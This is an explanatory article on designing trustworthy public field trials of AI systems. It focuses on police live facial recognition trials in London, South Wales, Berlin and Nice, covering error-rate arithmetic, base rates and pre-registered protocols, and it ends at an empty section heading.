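# How to design public field trials of AI systems that produce trustworthy evidence

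## What is a public field trial of an AI system, and what can it show?

A public field trial of an AI system is a time-limited use of the system under real conditions to produce evidence for a decision about it, usually whether to buy, extend, change or drop it. Organisers often call this a pilot. Police forces have trialled cameras that search crowds for people on a list, welfare offices have trialled software that picks out claims for checking, and hospitals have trialled software that reads scans. Most of the people included in these trials never volunteered, and were included because they happened to do something like walk down a street where a trial was running or file a claim during it.

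### How a field trial differs from other tests

Developers normally test a system several times before using it in public. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for testing systems that recognise people by their bodily features, divides technical testing into three types. A technology evaluation runs an algorithm on a stored collection of samples, such as photographs. A scenario evaluation tests the whole system, from camera to decision, on a recruited test crew in a mock-up of its intended setting. An operational evaluation measures the system in one real setting, on the population it is for. The same division works outside biometrics, and only the third type is a field trial. A city could test fraud-detection software on ten years of closed cases, then on invented claims in a mock office, and finally on real claims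 as they arrive.

The closer a test gets to real street conditions, the less control the tester has. With stored photographs, a tester knows who is in every picture, and can run the same faces through ten products and repeat the test a year later. *ISO/IEC 19795 Biometric Performance Testing and Reporting*, a set of slides on the standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the weather, the lighting and the way different people use the system as things that vary freely in an operational evaluation. Nobody knows for certain who walked past, either, so evaluators who want to count errors need extra observations or controls to establish the ground truth, meaning what was really the case, independently of the system.

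Laboratory results are still useful. NIST runs large-scale tests of facial recognition products. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, treats those tests as a good starting point but leaves each force to find out how they relate to the algorithm it has installed. However, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 2026 that the error rate of live facial recognition can rise by up to 9.3% outside a testing environment, and named crowds, poor images and partly hidden faces as factors.

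A sales demonstration can look just like a field trial, with the same street and cameras, but the vendor chooses the place, the light, the faces and the moment, and nobody counts the failures. A good demonstration proves that the system can work at least once, which is worth knowing about a new product, but a buyer cannot learn from it how often the system works.

### Informative and performative trials

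As a working test, a trial is informative if some possible result would change the decision. If the organisers would adopt the system whatever happened, the trial is performative, even if the data are excellent and everyone involved is sincere.

Jowell's *Trying It Out* (2003), a review of British government pilots for the Cabinet Office, defined a pilot as a rigorous early evaluation of a policy before national rollout, while the policy is "still open to adjustment in the light of the evidence compiled". Ettelt and Mays still quote this definition in *Policy piloting as policy learning* (2014). Jowell also considered a pilot successful if it exposed a flawed policy, since it may have averted a larger embarrassment. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, uses that passage in its advice to policymakers. According to PIRU, a British policy research unit, many pilots did not meet Jowell's definition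 because either nobody evaluated them or the government made its decision before the evaluators reported.

The test is hard to apply from outside, as a recent case shows. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on a trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition, and London expanded its use of the technology anyway. Whether the trial was performative depends on what the police had agreed beforehand would count against expansion. Without a criterion fixed in advance, the same results could be called excellent if the aim was to avoid flagging innocent travellers by mistake, or poor if it was to catch people.

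A trial can be useful even if no result would stop the system's adoption. Ettelt and Mays distinguish what national policymakers learn from a pilot, chiefly whether the policy works and at what cost, from what local managers learn by running it. A police force that has already decided to use a system may sensibly begin with a few short deployments to work out staffing and radio procedure. These deployments help the force prepare, but they give the public no reason to believe that adopting the system was the right choice.

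Legal rules on testing do not necessarily prevent performative trials. *Article 60* of the EU AI Act requires a company that tests certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, to follow a real-world testing plan. The Act defines the plan as a document covering objectives, methodology, places, population, duration, monitoring and conduct. The definition does not require the plan to state what result would count as failure, so on its wording alone a company could write a complete plan for a performative trial.

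### Matching, use and outcome

A trial can test up to three things: whether the system does its technical task, whether staff use its output well, and whether the outcome improves. Each depends partly on the one before, but a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

Functional performance is success at the technical task, such as matching faces. Operational effectiveness is whether using the system achieves the purpose it was bought for, such as less crime. Most technical testing measures only functional performance. ISO/IEC explicitly leave human factors, safety, privacy compliance and the balance of cost and benefit to other kinds of test, so a product could meet every requirement in their standard without anyone learning whether it was worth having.

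The outcome of using an AI system depends on the staff as well as the software. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on facial recognition in London, describes what happened to Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station in February 2024. The software matched him with his brother, who was on a police list. The officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Software can understandably confuse two brothers, but no measurement of matching accuracy would have revealed how the officers acted despite their doubt. Staff can also improve the outcome, since attentive operators can reject most of a weak system's bad alerts before anyone approaches a member of the public. NIST's slides treat systems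 that rely on a skilled human examiner as needing a different kind of evaluation because the result comes from the software and the examiner together.

Even if the matches are right and the officers behave well, arrests alone do not show how much difference the system made. POST reports that in 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, had 2,067 correct alerts, which led to 962 arrests. Officers might have found some of the same people that month by knocking on doors, and the officers standing by the cameras would otherwise have been doing something else. To credit the system with reducing crime, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened in the same place and period without it (the counterfactual). A system that matches poorly could still have a benefit. According to Metropolitan Police policy, the cameras may help to deter or disrupt crime, and a van parked in view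 could conceivably do that even if its software were mediocre.

Measuring all three is still useful. If evaluators measure only crime and it stays flat, they cannot tell whether the software missed people, the officers ignored its alerts, or the whole idea was mistaken.

### How live facial recognition works

Live facial recognition compares faces in a live camera feed with those on a watchlist and raises an alert when two are similar enough. Before a deployment, the police assemble the watchlist from images of people they are looking for, such as suspects or missing people. The software converts each image into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. According to the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), each algorithm has its own kind of template, so a force that changes its algorithm must regenerate every template from the original images. Old accuracy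 figures describe the algorithm that produced them, so an evaluator should be careful about applying them to a new one.

A camera then films people as they pass. It can only produce reliable face images within a zone of recognition, which is generally smaller than the area visible on screen, so somebody may walk through the picture without the software getting a usable image of their face. For each face it captures, the software makes a template, compares it with those on the watchlist and gives a similarity score. If the score exceeds a preset threshold, the software raises an alert. POST describes a scale from 0 to 1, with some police systems using a threshold of 0.6. If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face on the officers' screens.

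After an alert, an operator and specially trained officers on the street compare the two images side by side and judge whether the match is plausible. The College of Policing calls this adjudication and expects them to allow for things like glare, rain, a head covering or a downward glance. They have to decide quickly because the person is still walking. If the match looks plausible, an officer may stop the person, ask questions and check their identity.

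Usually nobody can be confident whether the alert was right until that identity check. The College calls an alert a "false alert" if the operator rejects it from the images alone, and a "confirmed false alert" if officers found it to be wrong after speaking to the person. A trial that reports only a total number of false alerts mixes the operators' opinions with checked facts. Evaluators have little chance to separate the two later, because the police delete watchlists within 24 hours and, with some exceptions, camera footage within 31 days. These deletions protect privacy, but they also mean that evaluators must arrange to gather their evidence at the time.

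### The error rates, and why both sides can be right

Three figures describe how well the matching works.

- The true positive identification rate is the share of passes by people on the watchlist that the system correctly flags. If ten listed people pass and it flags nine, the rate is 90%.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of passes by people not on the watchlist that the system wrongly flags. One wrong flag in 1,000 such passes is 0.1%.
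- Precision is the share of alerts that are correct.

Police guidance differs slightly from the international standard here. The ISO/IEC standard divides the number of false alerts by the number of passes by people who are not on the list, while the College of Policing divides it by everyone who passes. On a busy street the two rates are almost the same, because hardly anyone who passes is on the list.

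In ISO/IEC's formal notation, both identification rates depend on the number of people on the list and on the threshold. A longer list gives each passer-by more faces to be mistaken for. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more people. No single number can therefore express accuracy, as Essex Police's public account of its testing, *Live Facial Recognition*, acknowledges. Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, told the force that lowering its threshold to 51 would gain 1.7% in identifications, which was not necessarily worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms. Measurement can supply those two figures, but people still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each extra identification.

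An invented example shows how the rates combine. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other people.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who pass | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |
| Alert | 16 | about 100 | about 116 |
| No alert | 4 | about 99,880 | about 99,884 |

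Precision is 16 divided by 116, or about 14%. Roughly six alerts in seven point at the wrong person, even though 99.9% of people who are not on the list walk past unflagged. The cause is the base rate, the share of passers-by who are on the list at all. There are about 5,000 unlisted people for every listed one, so a tiny error rate among the unlisted still produces more alerts than a high success rate among the listed. If *p* is the base rate, TPIR the true positive identification rate and FPIR the false positive identification rate, then:

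precision = (*p* × TPIR) ÷ (*p* × TPIR + (1 − *p*) × FPIR)

If the crowd contained 200 listed people instead of 20, precision would rise to about 62% with the same software and threshold. Precision measured on one street therefore does not apply to another where listed people are rarer.

The false positive rate in the example is realistic. The College of Policing advises that it should be 0.1% or less in most situations, so a force could operate at that limit and still get mostly false alerts. Current systems can do far better. POST gives the Metropolitan Police's rate for 2024–25 as 0.0003%, with only 10 of 2,077 alerts false, a precision of 99.5%. At that rate, the invented crowd would produce less than one false alert on average, and precision would be about 98%. The base-rate problem therefore means that a system needs a very low false positive rate when the people sought are rare. On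 these figures, at least, London's police now achieve one. The number of alerts doesn't show how many listed people walked past without triggering one. The College says a force can measure that only by seeding, which means sending known people past the cameras.

In the invented example, the system leaves 99.9% of unlisted people alone, yet 86% of its alerts are wrong, so a supporter and a critic can each cite a true figure. A similar dispute followed the first London trials. In 2019, University of Essex researchers reported that eight of 42 matches had proved correct, an error rate of 81%. The Metropolitan Police objected to the report's "negative and unbalanced tone", according to Verdict, and put the error rate at one in 1,000. Paul Bischoff, a privacy advocate, told Silicon UK that the figures differed because the police had divided the wrong matches by all the faces scanned, while the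 researchers had divided them by all the matches.

Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology, cites a third figure from the same research, which found that 14 of the 22 matches leading to a stop, or 64%, were wrong. The eight correct matches give a success rate of 19% per alert but 36% per stop, because operators discarded some alerts before they led to a stop.

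Big Brother Watch argues that the false positive identification rate makes the system look better than it is because it ignores how many matches were right. It points to South Wales, where 2,825 of 3,140 alerts (about 90%) were false. The arithmetic is correct, and an officer who has just received an alert needs to know the precision, which is the chance that the alert has identified the right person. But a shopper who wants to know the risk of a false alert on the way to the station needs the false positive rate, so the police can fairly publish it. Either side misleads readers if it presents its preferred figure as *the* accuracy of the system. A trial report that gives the raw counts (faces scanned, alerts, stops, confirmed matches) lets readers work out whichever rate they need.

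### Why so much of the evidence comes from policing

Crime-prediction software is the other police technology with an unusually good record of trials. It uses records of past crimes to estimate where crime is likely to happen next or, in some products, who is likely to be involved. A common version divides a city into small cells, ranks them by risk for the coming shift and gives patrols a list of the highest-risk cells. The Metropolitan Police use a simpler, related method to choose sites for facial recognition. According to Holgate and Farbey, the force divides London into hexagons 400 metres across and scores each by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they did and the number of days on which they occurred.

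Trials of the two technologies provide complementary evidence. Live facial recognition produces events that an evaluator can count, from alert to stop to identity check, so its trials are most useful for studying matching and what officers do with a match. Crime-prediction software makes predictions for particular places and shifts, so a police department can randomly choose which areas or days get the software's advice and then compare crime between them. Some departments have run such experiments, which are more useful for studying outcomes.

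Controversy has also helped, because campaigners, judges, academics and parliamentary researchers have all examined the facial recognition figures, often hoping for opposite results. Few other public uses of AI have had such hostile readers. Decisions about the technology are also still being made. By March 2026, POST reports, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, and the government planned to buy 40 more camera vans for a national rollout. A pilot of fixed cameras had been running in south London since October 2025, and its results were still unpublished when POST wrote.

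Policing is unusual in some ways. The people sought are very rare, a wrong alert can lead an officer to physically stop someone, and the data contain no record of the people the system misses. By contrast, a hospital testing software that reads scans will often learn later whether the software was right, when a biopsy result comes back or the patient returns with symptoms.

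## What did the first police facial recognition trials show, and what did they miss?

Between 2016 and 2020, police in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice tested live facial recognition on real crowds. The two British forces searched for people they wanted to find and sent officers to stop them, while the Berlin and Nice organisers searched for volunteers. This choice determined much of what each trial could show. The British forces learned what happens after an alert, but their data did not record the wanted people the software missed. The Berlin organisers could count the volunteers it missed, but no officer had to decide whether to stop anyone.

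### London: what happened to 42 alerts

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between August 2016 and February 2019, nine in London and one with Humberside Police at the port of Hull. They set up cameras at the Notting Hill Carnival, at the Remembrance Sunday ceremony, at a shopping centre in Stratford and on the streets of Soho and Romford. The software was NeoFace, from the Japanese company NEC. In December 2018 Ivan Balhatchet, who led the work, said a full evaluation would follow the tenth trial, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police conducting final live facial recognition trials before full evaluation*.

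The watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 people. At first the police listed people wanted for a range of offences, and sometimes the only reason officers gave for including someone was that the person was of local interest. By the final trials the list held only people wanted for violence-related offences, according to the force's own account in Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019).

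The disputed 81% error rate comes from Pete Fussey, a sociologist, and Daragh Murray, a human rights lawyer, both University of Essex researchers. They observed the last six deployments and followed each alert from the control room to the street (Fussey and Murray, 2019, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*). The system raised 46 alerts. They excluded three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat match of a person who walked past twice, which left 42.

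According to the alert-by-alert records, officers judged 16 of the 42 alerts not credible and took no action. They tried to stop the other 26 people, lost four of them in the crowd and checked the identity of 22. The match was wrong for 14 of those 22 and right for eight.

| Deployment | People on watchlist | Alerts counted | Judged not credible | Lost in crowd | Wrong person | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
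| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers confirmed eight matches, but the number of correct matches may have been higher because nobody checked 20 other people the system flagged. Precision was between 19%, if none of those 20 alerts was right, and 67%, if all of them were. The true figure is probably much nearer 19%, because some of the rejected alerts had matched people of a different sex or ethnicity from the person on the list.

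Still, operators could be wrong to reject a match. On the second day in Soho, officers in the van were starting to conclude from an age difference that an alert was false, but a colleague had already run out to stop the person, who turned out to be wanted. In Romford, operators in the control room dismissed an alert, but officers on the street saw it on a handheld device, stopped the person and confirmed the match.

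Operators also accepted too many alerts. At Stratford they acted on every alert they could respond to, and the system had misidentified all five people they stopped. They did not reject an alert until almost midway through the third of the six observed deployments. By the last deployment, their practice was to stop the person whenever those in the van disagreed about a match.

Newspapers and broadcasters left out most of this detail. Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported for ABC News that 81% of the suspects flagged were innocent. Identity checks had shown only that 14 of the 42 people flagged, a third, were the wrong person. Even those people were not necessarily innocent. Officers arrested one person whom the software misidentified in Soho but who was wanted for an offence that did not qualify for the watchlist.

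A correct match could also be useless. One of the eight people correctly identified was no longer wanted, because the courts had already dealt with the case. Another said the courts had also dealt with the offence on the watchlist, and officers arrested that person for a lesser one. An evaluator who measured only matching would count both cases as successes. Staff had compiled the watchlists by hand from several databases, sometimes by cropping screenshots, so entries went out of date.

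### The police reply and the 2020 report

The Metropolitan Police responded to the 81% figure with its own figure of 0.1%, which is the number of wrong alerts as a share of all faces scanned rather than of all alerts. If the force treated all 34 unconfirmed alerts as wrong, that rate implies that about 34,000 faces were scanned. Deputy Assistant Commissioner Duncan Ball said that the deployments had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*).

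Fussey and Murray mention a third method, which evaluators used in South Wales. It counts an alert as false only if the operator rejects it. The London false-alert rate would then be 38%, or 16 of 42. This method is the hardest of the three to defend, because all 14 people wrongly stopped in London would count as correct matches.

In 2020 the Metropolitan Police and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, published their own report on the trials. Its totals differ from the Essex figures because it covers all ten deployments, including four that Fussey and Murray did not watch. Officers engaged with 27 people after alerts, confirmed ten matches and made nine arrests. Subtracting the Essex figures leaves five stops and two correct matches for those four deployments, so the two sets of counts are compatible.

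These four earlier deployments are easy to forget because the argument in 2019 was about the later six. They produced 104 alerts, 96 of them at the 2017 carnival, where the force was still using an older algorithm. Critics found the 19% from the later six deployments damning, but the result for the whole programme was worse, with officers confirming ten of 150 alerts, or about 7%.

The figures for Romford in February 2019 are harder to reconcile. *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper on judging whether such deployments are proportionate, takes its figures from the police report: 10,100 people in six and three-quarter hours, 13 positive matches and three arrests. Fussey and Murray list 16 alerts that day, three of them confirmed. The 13 may be the unconfirmed alerts (16 minus three), in which case the later paper has mislabelled them.

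When the police force adopted facial recognition, it said the cameras in the trials had identified 70% of the wanted suspects who walked past, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. The force could not have measured this on real suspects, because it had no way of knowing which of them had passed unnoticed. The figure probably comes from what the police called the blue list, a separate watchlist of officers, technical staff and others involved in the trials, which they used to monitor the system. If so, the 70% measures how often the system identified people involved in the trials, whose photographs may have been newer and better than those of wanted suspects.

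### South Wales: 69 deployments and no measure of crime

South Wales Police used the same company's software at 69 deployments between 2017 and 2020. Most were at large concerts, festivals and sporting events (Fussey and Murray, 2023, *Policing Uses of Live Facial Recognition in the United Kingdom*), but the force also used the cameras at royal visits and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. Evaluators from Cardiff University, who reported in 2018, described the aim as testing overall utility. The force also wanted to know whether the technology prevented crime.

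The evaluators could not quantify any effect on crime. Suppose police record 12 thefts at a rugby international with cameras outside. To work out how many thefts the cameras prevented, an evaluator needs a similar match with a similar crowd and no cameras. Deployments chosen one event at a time don't provide that comparison. Each event also drew a different crowd, and extra officers stood ready to respond to alerts. If thefts had fallen, the extra officers might have been the reason.

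The Cardiff team learned more about the watchlists. The force sorted people into red, amber and green lists by how much they interested it and how dangerous it thought they were. The lists for two deployments that later came before the courts included people suspected of any crime in the area, people who might be vulnerable, and others about whom the police simply wanted intelligence. Some of the pictures were poor ones from social media, which reportedly made the whole system perform noticeably worse. The evaluators therefore ran an extra controlled test of image quality, and the force changed the make-up of its lists from time to time. The team thought that the size and composition of a list made a difference but could not say exactly how or why.

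Changing the watchlists was sensible for a force learning to use a tool, but it meant that the results from 2017 and from later deployments came from somewhat different systems, so nobody could simply add them up. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found the force's use of the technology unlawful in *Bridges*.

Ministers had a stronger case for using the software to search custody photographs for a suspect caught on recorded footage. The Home Office's *Fact sheet on live facial recognition used by police* (2019) reports that South Wales Police made around 100 identifications a month this way, half of which led to an outcome such as a caution or charge. Officers usually had an answer within minutes, down from about fourteen days. The change in waiting time is a before-and-after comparison on a task with a clear result, but these figures cannot show whether scanning a live crowd is worthwhile.

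### Berlin and Nice: searching for volunteers

The German Federal Police and the rail operator Deutsche Bahn tested three facial recognition products side by side at Berlin's Südkreuz station from August 2017 to July 2018. They wanted to know whether the technology could help police at railway stations. The watchlist contained only volunteers, 312 in the first phase and 201 in the second. Each volunteer carried a transmitter that logged when they passed, which gave the organisers a record of who had been there that didn't depend on the software. They could therefore count misses as well as hits among ordinary commuters in normal station lighting.

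The interior ministry called the trial a success and put the accuracy at 80%. Critics disputed that figure, including the researcher Anna Verena Eireiner, who wrote in 2020 that the success rates ranged from 12% to 65.8%. Rates in that range can't average 80%, so the two sides must have been counting different things.

The use of three products is a likely explanation. If a pass counts as a hit whenever at least one product recognises the volunteer, the combined hit rate will be higher than that of any single product. For example, if three hypothetical products recognised 65%, 30% and 20% of passes and their misses were independent, all three would miss about 20% of passes (0.35 × 0.70 × 0.80), giving a combined hit rate of about 80%. In practice, all three would probably miss a face in deep shadow, so the gain would be smaller.

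A combined rate fairly measures what a station could achieve by running three systems at once, but it would mislead anyone planning to buy only one. Combining the systems adds up their false alerts, because a false alert from any of the three counts. The combined hit rate therefore needs to appear next to the combined false positive rate and the separate results for each product. The ministry also had not defined "efficient" in advance, so it could choose the most flattering number afterwards.

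The Nice trial was much smaller. For three days in February 2019, the city tested software at one entrance to its carnival, using six cameras at four security gates. A Monaco company supplied the software for free. Volunteers acted out scenes such as a lost child in the crowd or a wanted person arriving at the gate. One test, which checked whether people matched their own photographs, used eight volunteers, including one in disguise and one whose photograph was 40 years old.

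The city declared the trial a success, and its mayor, Christian Estrosi, argued for legislation to allow more. Testing old photographs and disguises was useful, but eight people are too few to support a claim about reliability. Even recognising all eight would not have been enough, because a product that fails 30% of the time would do that in about one attempt in 17. Recognising faces was also easier at the entrance than on most streets, because security staff were slowing people down to search their bags.

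### Were the British trials useful learning?

The police had reasonable arguments for trying the technology on real operations. Paul Wiles, who then monitored police use of biometrics as Biometrics Commissioner, had written that there was good evidence on matching passport photographs at airports but little on matching faces in a crowd. Carefully designed trials could fill that gap. In April 2019 the Metropolitan Police also ran a trial with a watchlist of only volunteers. Members of its evaluation team told Fussey and Murray that they learned little about policing from it, because the findings did not translate well to real operations. That is plausible, since a trial with volunteers would not have shown how quickly officers in a van persuade themselves that a match is correct.

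The force kept a log of lessons and acted on some of them. It fixed faults in the officers' handheld devices, tightened the criteria for the watchlist, bought better cameras after Soho and chose the street teams' positions more carefully. Wiles told a parliamentary committee that the early work could have been accused of being "slightly haphazard" but that the methods improved once outside experts joined.

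The alert threshold was 0.55 throughout the six observed deployments. In Soho and on the first Romford day, every alert that officers rejected or disproved scored below 0.60, while four of the five confirmed matches scored above it. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a higher threshold would have spared several people a needless stop and missed one correct match.

These are mostly lessons about how to run the system. The London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, pointed out that the police could have first measured errors in a simulation with people who had agreed to take part. It thought the force would have had a better reason to test the system on the public after exhausting that option. Because the police tested on the public first, false alerts affected people such as a 14-year-old Black schoolboy, whom plain-clothes officers led into a side street by the wrists.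 Wiles had a related objection to the word "trial". He thought the police used it to mean trying something before using it operationally, whereas he took it to mean gathering evidence and then deciding whether to go ahead.

Fussey and Murray found no clear research plan for the non-technical aims, such as showing that the technology was useful to the police. At Stratford, for example, the cameras were at a shopping centre, but local intelligence put the concentrations of crime some distance away. Senior officers attributed much of the crime to homeless people, few of whom went into the centre. Whether or not crime fell there, the police would have learned little about the problem they had described.

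The changes between deployments also made it hard to learn why results improved. Officers confirmed none of the matches at Stratford and eight in Soho and Romford. Between these deployments, the force had moved to new places, lengthened the watchlist and, for Romford, changed the cameras, while operators had become more sceptical. The 2020 police report attributes the rise in arrests to the longer watchlists. This may well be right, since a list with more wanted people gives officers more chances to find one. But the deployment with the most alerts, the second in Romford, had the shortest list of the last four, and Fussey and Murray found no clear relationship between the length of the list and the number of alerts. To isolate the effect of the list's length, the force would have had to change it and keep the rest of the setup the same.

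### Three tests for the four trials

A 2025 academic comparison of the four trials assesses whether they were epistemically, ethically and legally responsible. The epistemic test is whether a trial is designed to produce sound knowledge. Organisers should state its purpose, measures and success criteria beforehand, use methods that suit the purpose, and be frank about errors. The ethical test requires them to protect both participants and bystanders from harm, normally with informed consent. The legal test requires them to work out before the trial begins which rights it affects and how to respect them.

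The Berlin trial does best on the epistemic test, because a busy station was the right place to learn how the software would work at stations, and the transmitters made it possible to count the people it missed. But the trial had no criterion for success. The London and South Wales trials were meant to test whether the technology helps police catch people, which is harder to establish, and according to the comparison, neither produced clear evidence that it did. Both forces also posted more officers around the cameras than an ordinary shift could spare, so even a good arrest rate might not have carried over to routine use.

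The comparison is especially critical of the 2020 police report, which concluded that the technology would make London safer. That report compared the effort per arrest with the cost of a manhunt, but left out the cost of the equipment. A manhunt is also a search for one very dangerous person, whereas the watchlists included people wanted for many reasons. The criticism is fair because, although nine arrests in ten deployments may have been worth having, nobody had measured whether London was any safer.

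Using volunteers made the legal and ethical tests easier to meet but did not resolve every issue, because commuters who had not signed up also passed through the cameras' view at Südkreuz. The British forces took on far more risk, since each alert could lead an officer to confront a stranger.

The comparison is too harsh in treating the London trials as unable to measure misses at all. They could not measure misses for wanted people, but they could for people on the blue list. The comparison also relies on public documents in English, so it covers London much more fully than Berlin or Nice, where there may have been failings that nobody described in English.

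### Two decisions in January 2020

The Metropolitan Police announced on 24 January 2020 that it would start using live facial recognition operationally. *MPS announces operational use of live facial recognition* (Thompson, 2020) reported that watchlists would hold up to 2,500 people, mainly suspects in serious violence, gun and knife crime and child sexual exploitation. The force cited two results from its trials, the 70% hit rate and a false alert for one person in 1,000. Both measure functional performance. They gave Londoners some idea of how well the cameras matched faces, but didn't show whether using them would reduce violence.

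The trials were also too small to show much about which groups were wrongly flagged most often. The police had to guess the ethnicity of the people the system flagged, and there were few confirmed mistakes to compare. False alerts had become very rare by 2025, but eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Ten cases are too few to establish why most of those wrongly flagged were black. The cause could be the software, the choice of neighbourhoods or who was on the watchlists.

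In the same month, by contrast, Germany's interior ministry decided not to install facial recognition at stations and airports for the time being and to put up more ordinary cameras instead. The hit rates may not have been the deciding factor, since the Federal Police had judged the technology potentially valuable. They had also said that someone first had to decide who would be responsible for it and which databases it would search.

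## What should be decided before a trial starts?

Germany's interior ministry could call the Berlin trial a success partly because nobody had defined success beforehand. A protocol, or written plan, guards against this by fixing the question, the measures, the analysis and the criteria for success before the trial starts.

### What a protocol fixes

The organisers first need to settle which decision the trial will inform, such as whether to buy two camera vans in December. An aim like "exploring the potential of facial recognition" is not enough, because every possible result is compatible with it. They then need to state which main question will govern the decision. They can ask others too, but without a stated main question, they may let a good answer to a minor question outweigh a bad answer to the important one.

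The main measure is the number used to answer the trial's question, and it needs an exact definition. In London, officers arrested a person whom the software had misidentified but who was wanted for something else. Without a definition, that case could count as an arrest or as an error.

The protocol should also fix the software version, the threshold, the cameras and the rules for the watchlist. If these change halfway, as they did in South Wales, the results combine the performance of different systems. The Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), written for UK government departments, asks evaluators to specify which AI model they tested and how staff used it, and to document precisely what "business as usual" consists of before the AI is introduced. Without that record, organisers can later choose the comparison that makes the system look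 best, such as the expensive manhunt in the Metropolitan Police's 2020 report.

Organisers should set the sample size and end date in advance, because otherwise they could stop the trial after a week of good results. Innovation Growth Lab's *IGL Statistical Analysis Plan Template* (2026) warns that if a trial can detect only effects larger than the smallest one that matters for policy, its findings may not help anyone decide. Organisers should also set rules for the analysis, such as whether to include data from rainy days. They should state which results would count as success and which as failure, and who will publish the findings whatever they are.

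### Choosing the measure afterwards

A police force that records arrests, faces scanned, false alerts and public opinion during a trial of facial recognition cameras can find something true and favourable to report after almost any result. If there are many arrests, it can report those. If there are none, it can report that it scanned half a million faces with very few false alerts, and if there are also many false alerts, it can report that most people it surveyed supported the cameras.

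The more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look impressive by accident. If a system has no effect and each of ten independent measures has a 5% chance of looking impressive, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, since arrests and charges tend to rise together, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. Splitting the results by age, sex or location creates more chances of an accidental finding. The Australian Treasury's *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans* accepts that such analyses are worthwhile but says evaluators should label them "exploratory".

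### A real protocol: the West Midlands, 2020

In 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, planned to test assisted facial recognition with West Midlands Police and Kent Police. An investigator gives this software a photograph of one person and some recorded footage, then checks the possible matches it returns. *Retrospective Assisted Facial Recognition Trial on Historic Criminal Case Data* (2020), the Home Office's paper for the local police ethics committee, said the decision at stake was whether there was a business case for the police to use the technology.

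The plan, the Home Office's *Research Protocol*, was a 13-page draft with three questions: whether reviewers using the software would reach the same conclusions as the original investigators, how long they would take compared with a manual review, and which features of the footage affected performance. Nine police reviewers would use the software on footage from closed cases. The threshold would start at 55% because false matches had become unacceptably common below about that level in earlier tests.

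Nobody knew for certain who was in the footage, so the researchers defined substitutes for ground truth. They would count a software match that the original investigators had not recorded as probably correct if more than half of the nine reviewers accepted it. They would count a miss if the software failed to find someone the investigators had recorded.

To measure speed, the researchers would divide the review time by the length of the clip, so a 20-minute clip reviewed in ten minutes would score 0.5. Investigators do not routinely record how long a review takes, so the researchers assumed that a manual review lasts at least as long as the footage. This assumption probably understates the time saved. In a study they cited, specialist officers took an average of 59 minutes to review 18 minutes of crowded footage. At that pace, a manual review of the 20-minute clip would take over an hour,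 so reviewing it in ten minutes would save about 55 minutes, but the researchers would report a saving of ten.

The draft also still listed the number and length of the clips as "TBD". It put the time measures under the question about conclusions, and the measures of agreement under the question about time. It had no category for a match that both the original investigators and the software had found but most of the nine reviewers rejected. Most importantly, it didn't specify any result that would count for or against investing in the software.

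Because the plan was in writing, the ethics committee could question it in detail. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *WMP & Home Office Responses May 2020* (2020) records that members asked whether 55% was too low. The Home Office replied that investigators working through recorded footage have time to reject bad matches and would rather see too many than miss a real one. Members also asked when someone would fill in the missing numbers and what "performance" meant. Their questions about bias revealed that the study would probably search for only two to four people, far too few to show whether the software worked worse for some groups.

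In *Ethics Committee Proposed Advice May 2020* (2020), the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's ethics committee asked for more information and suggested new manual reviews, because the old logs were unlikely to show which doubtful faces investigators had considered and rejected. It also objected that the trial left out false positives and so could not show whether the technology "works" in a wider sense. This overstates the gap, since the researchers did plan to count probable false matches, but they would not learn where a false match might lead a live investigation.

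The Home Office had acknowledged most of these limits. It wrote that the study would not produce statistics that reliably measured effectiveness, and it presented the work as the first in a series. It also conceded to the committee that "trial" was perhaps a misleading word. The design was defensible for an exploratory study. It is unclear whether the study ever ran, since West Midlands Police (2022) told a member of the public that it had no ongoing or planned trials of facial recognition.

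### The 2026 railway pilot

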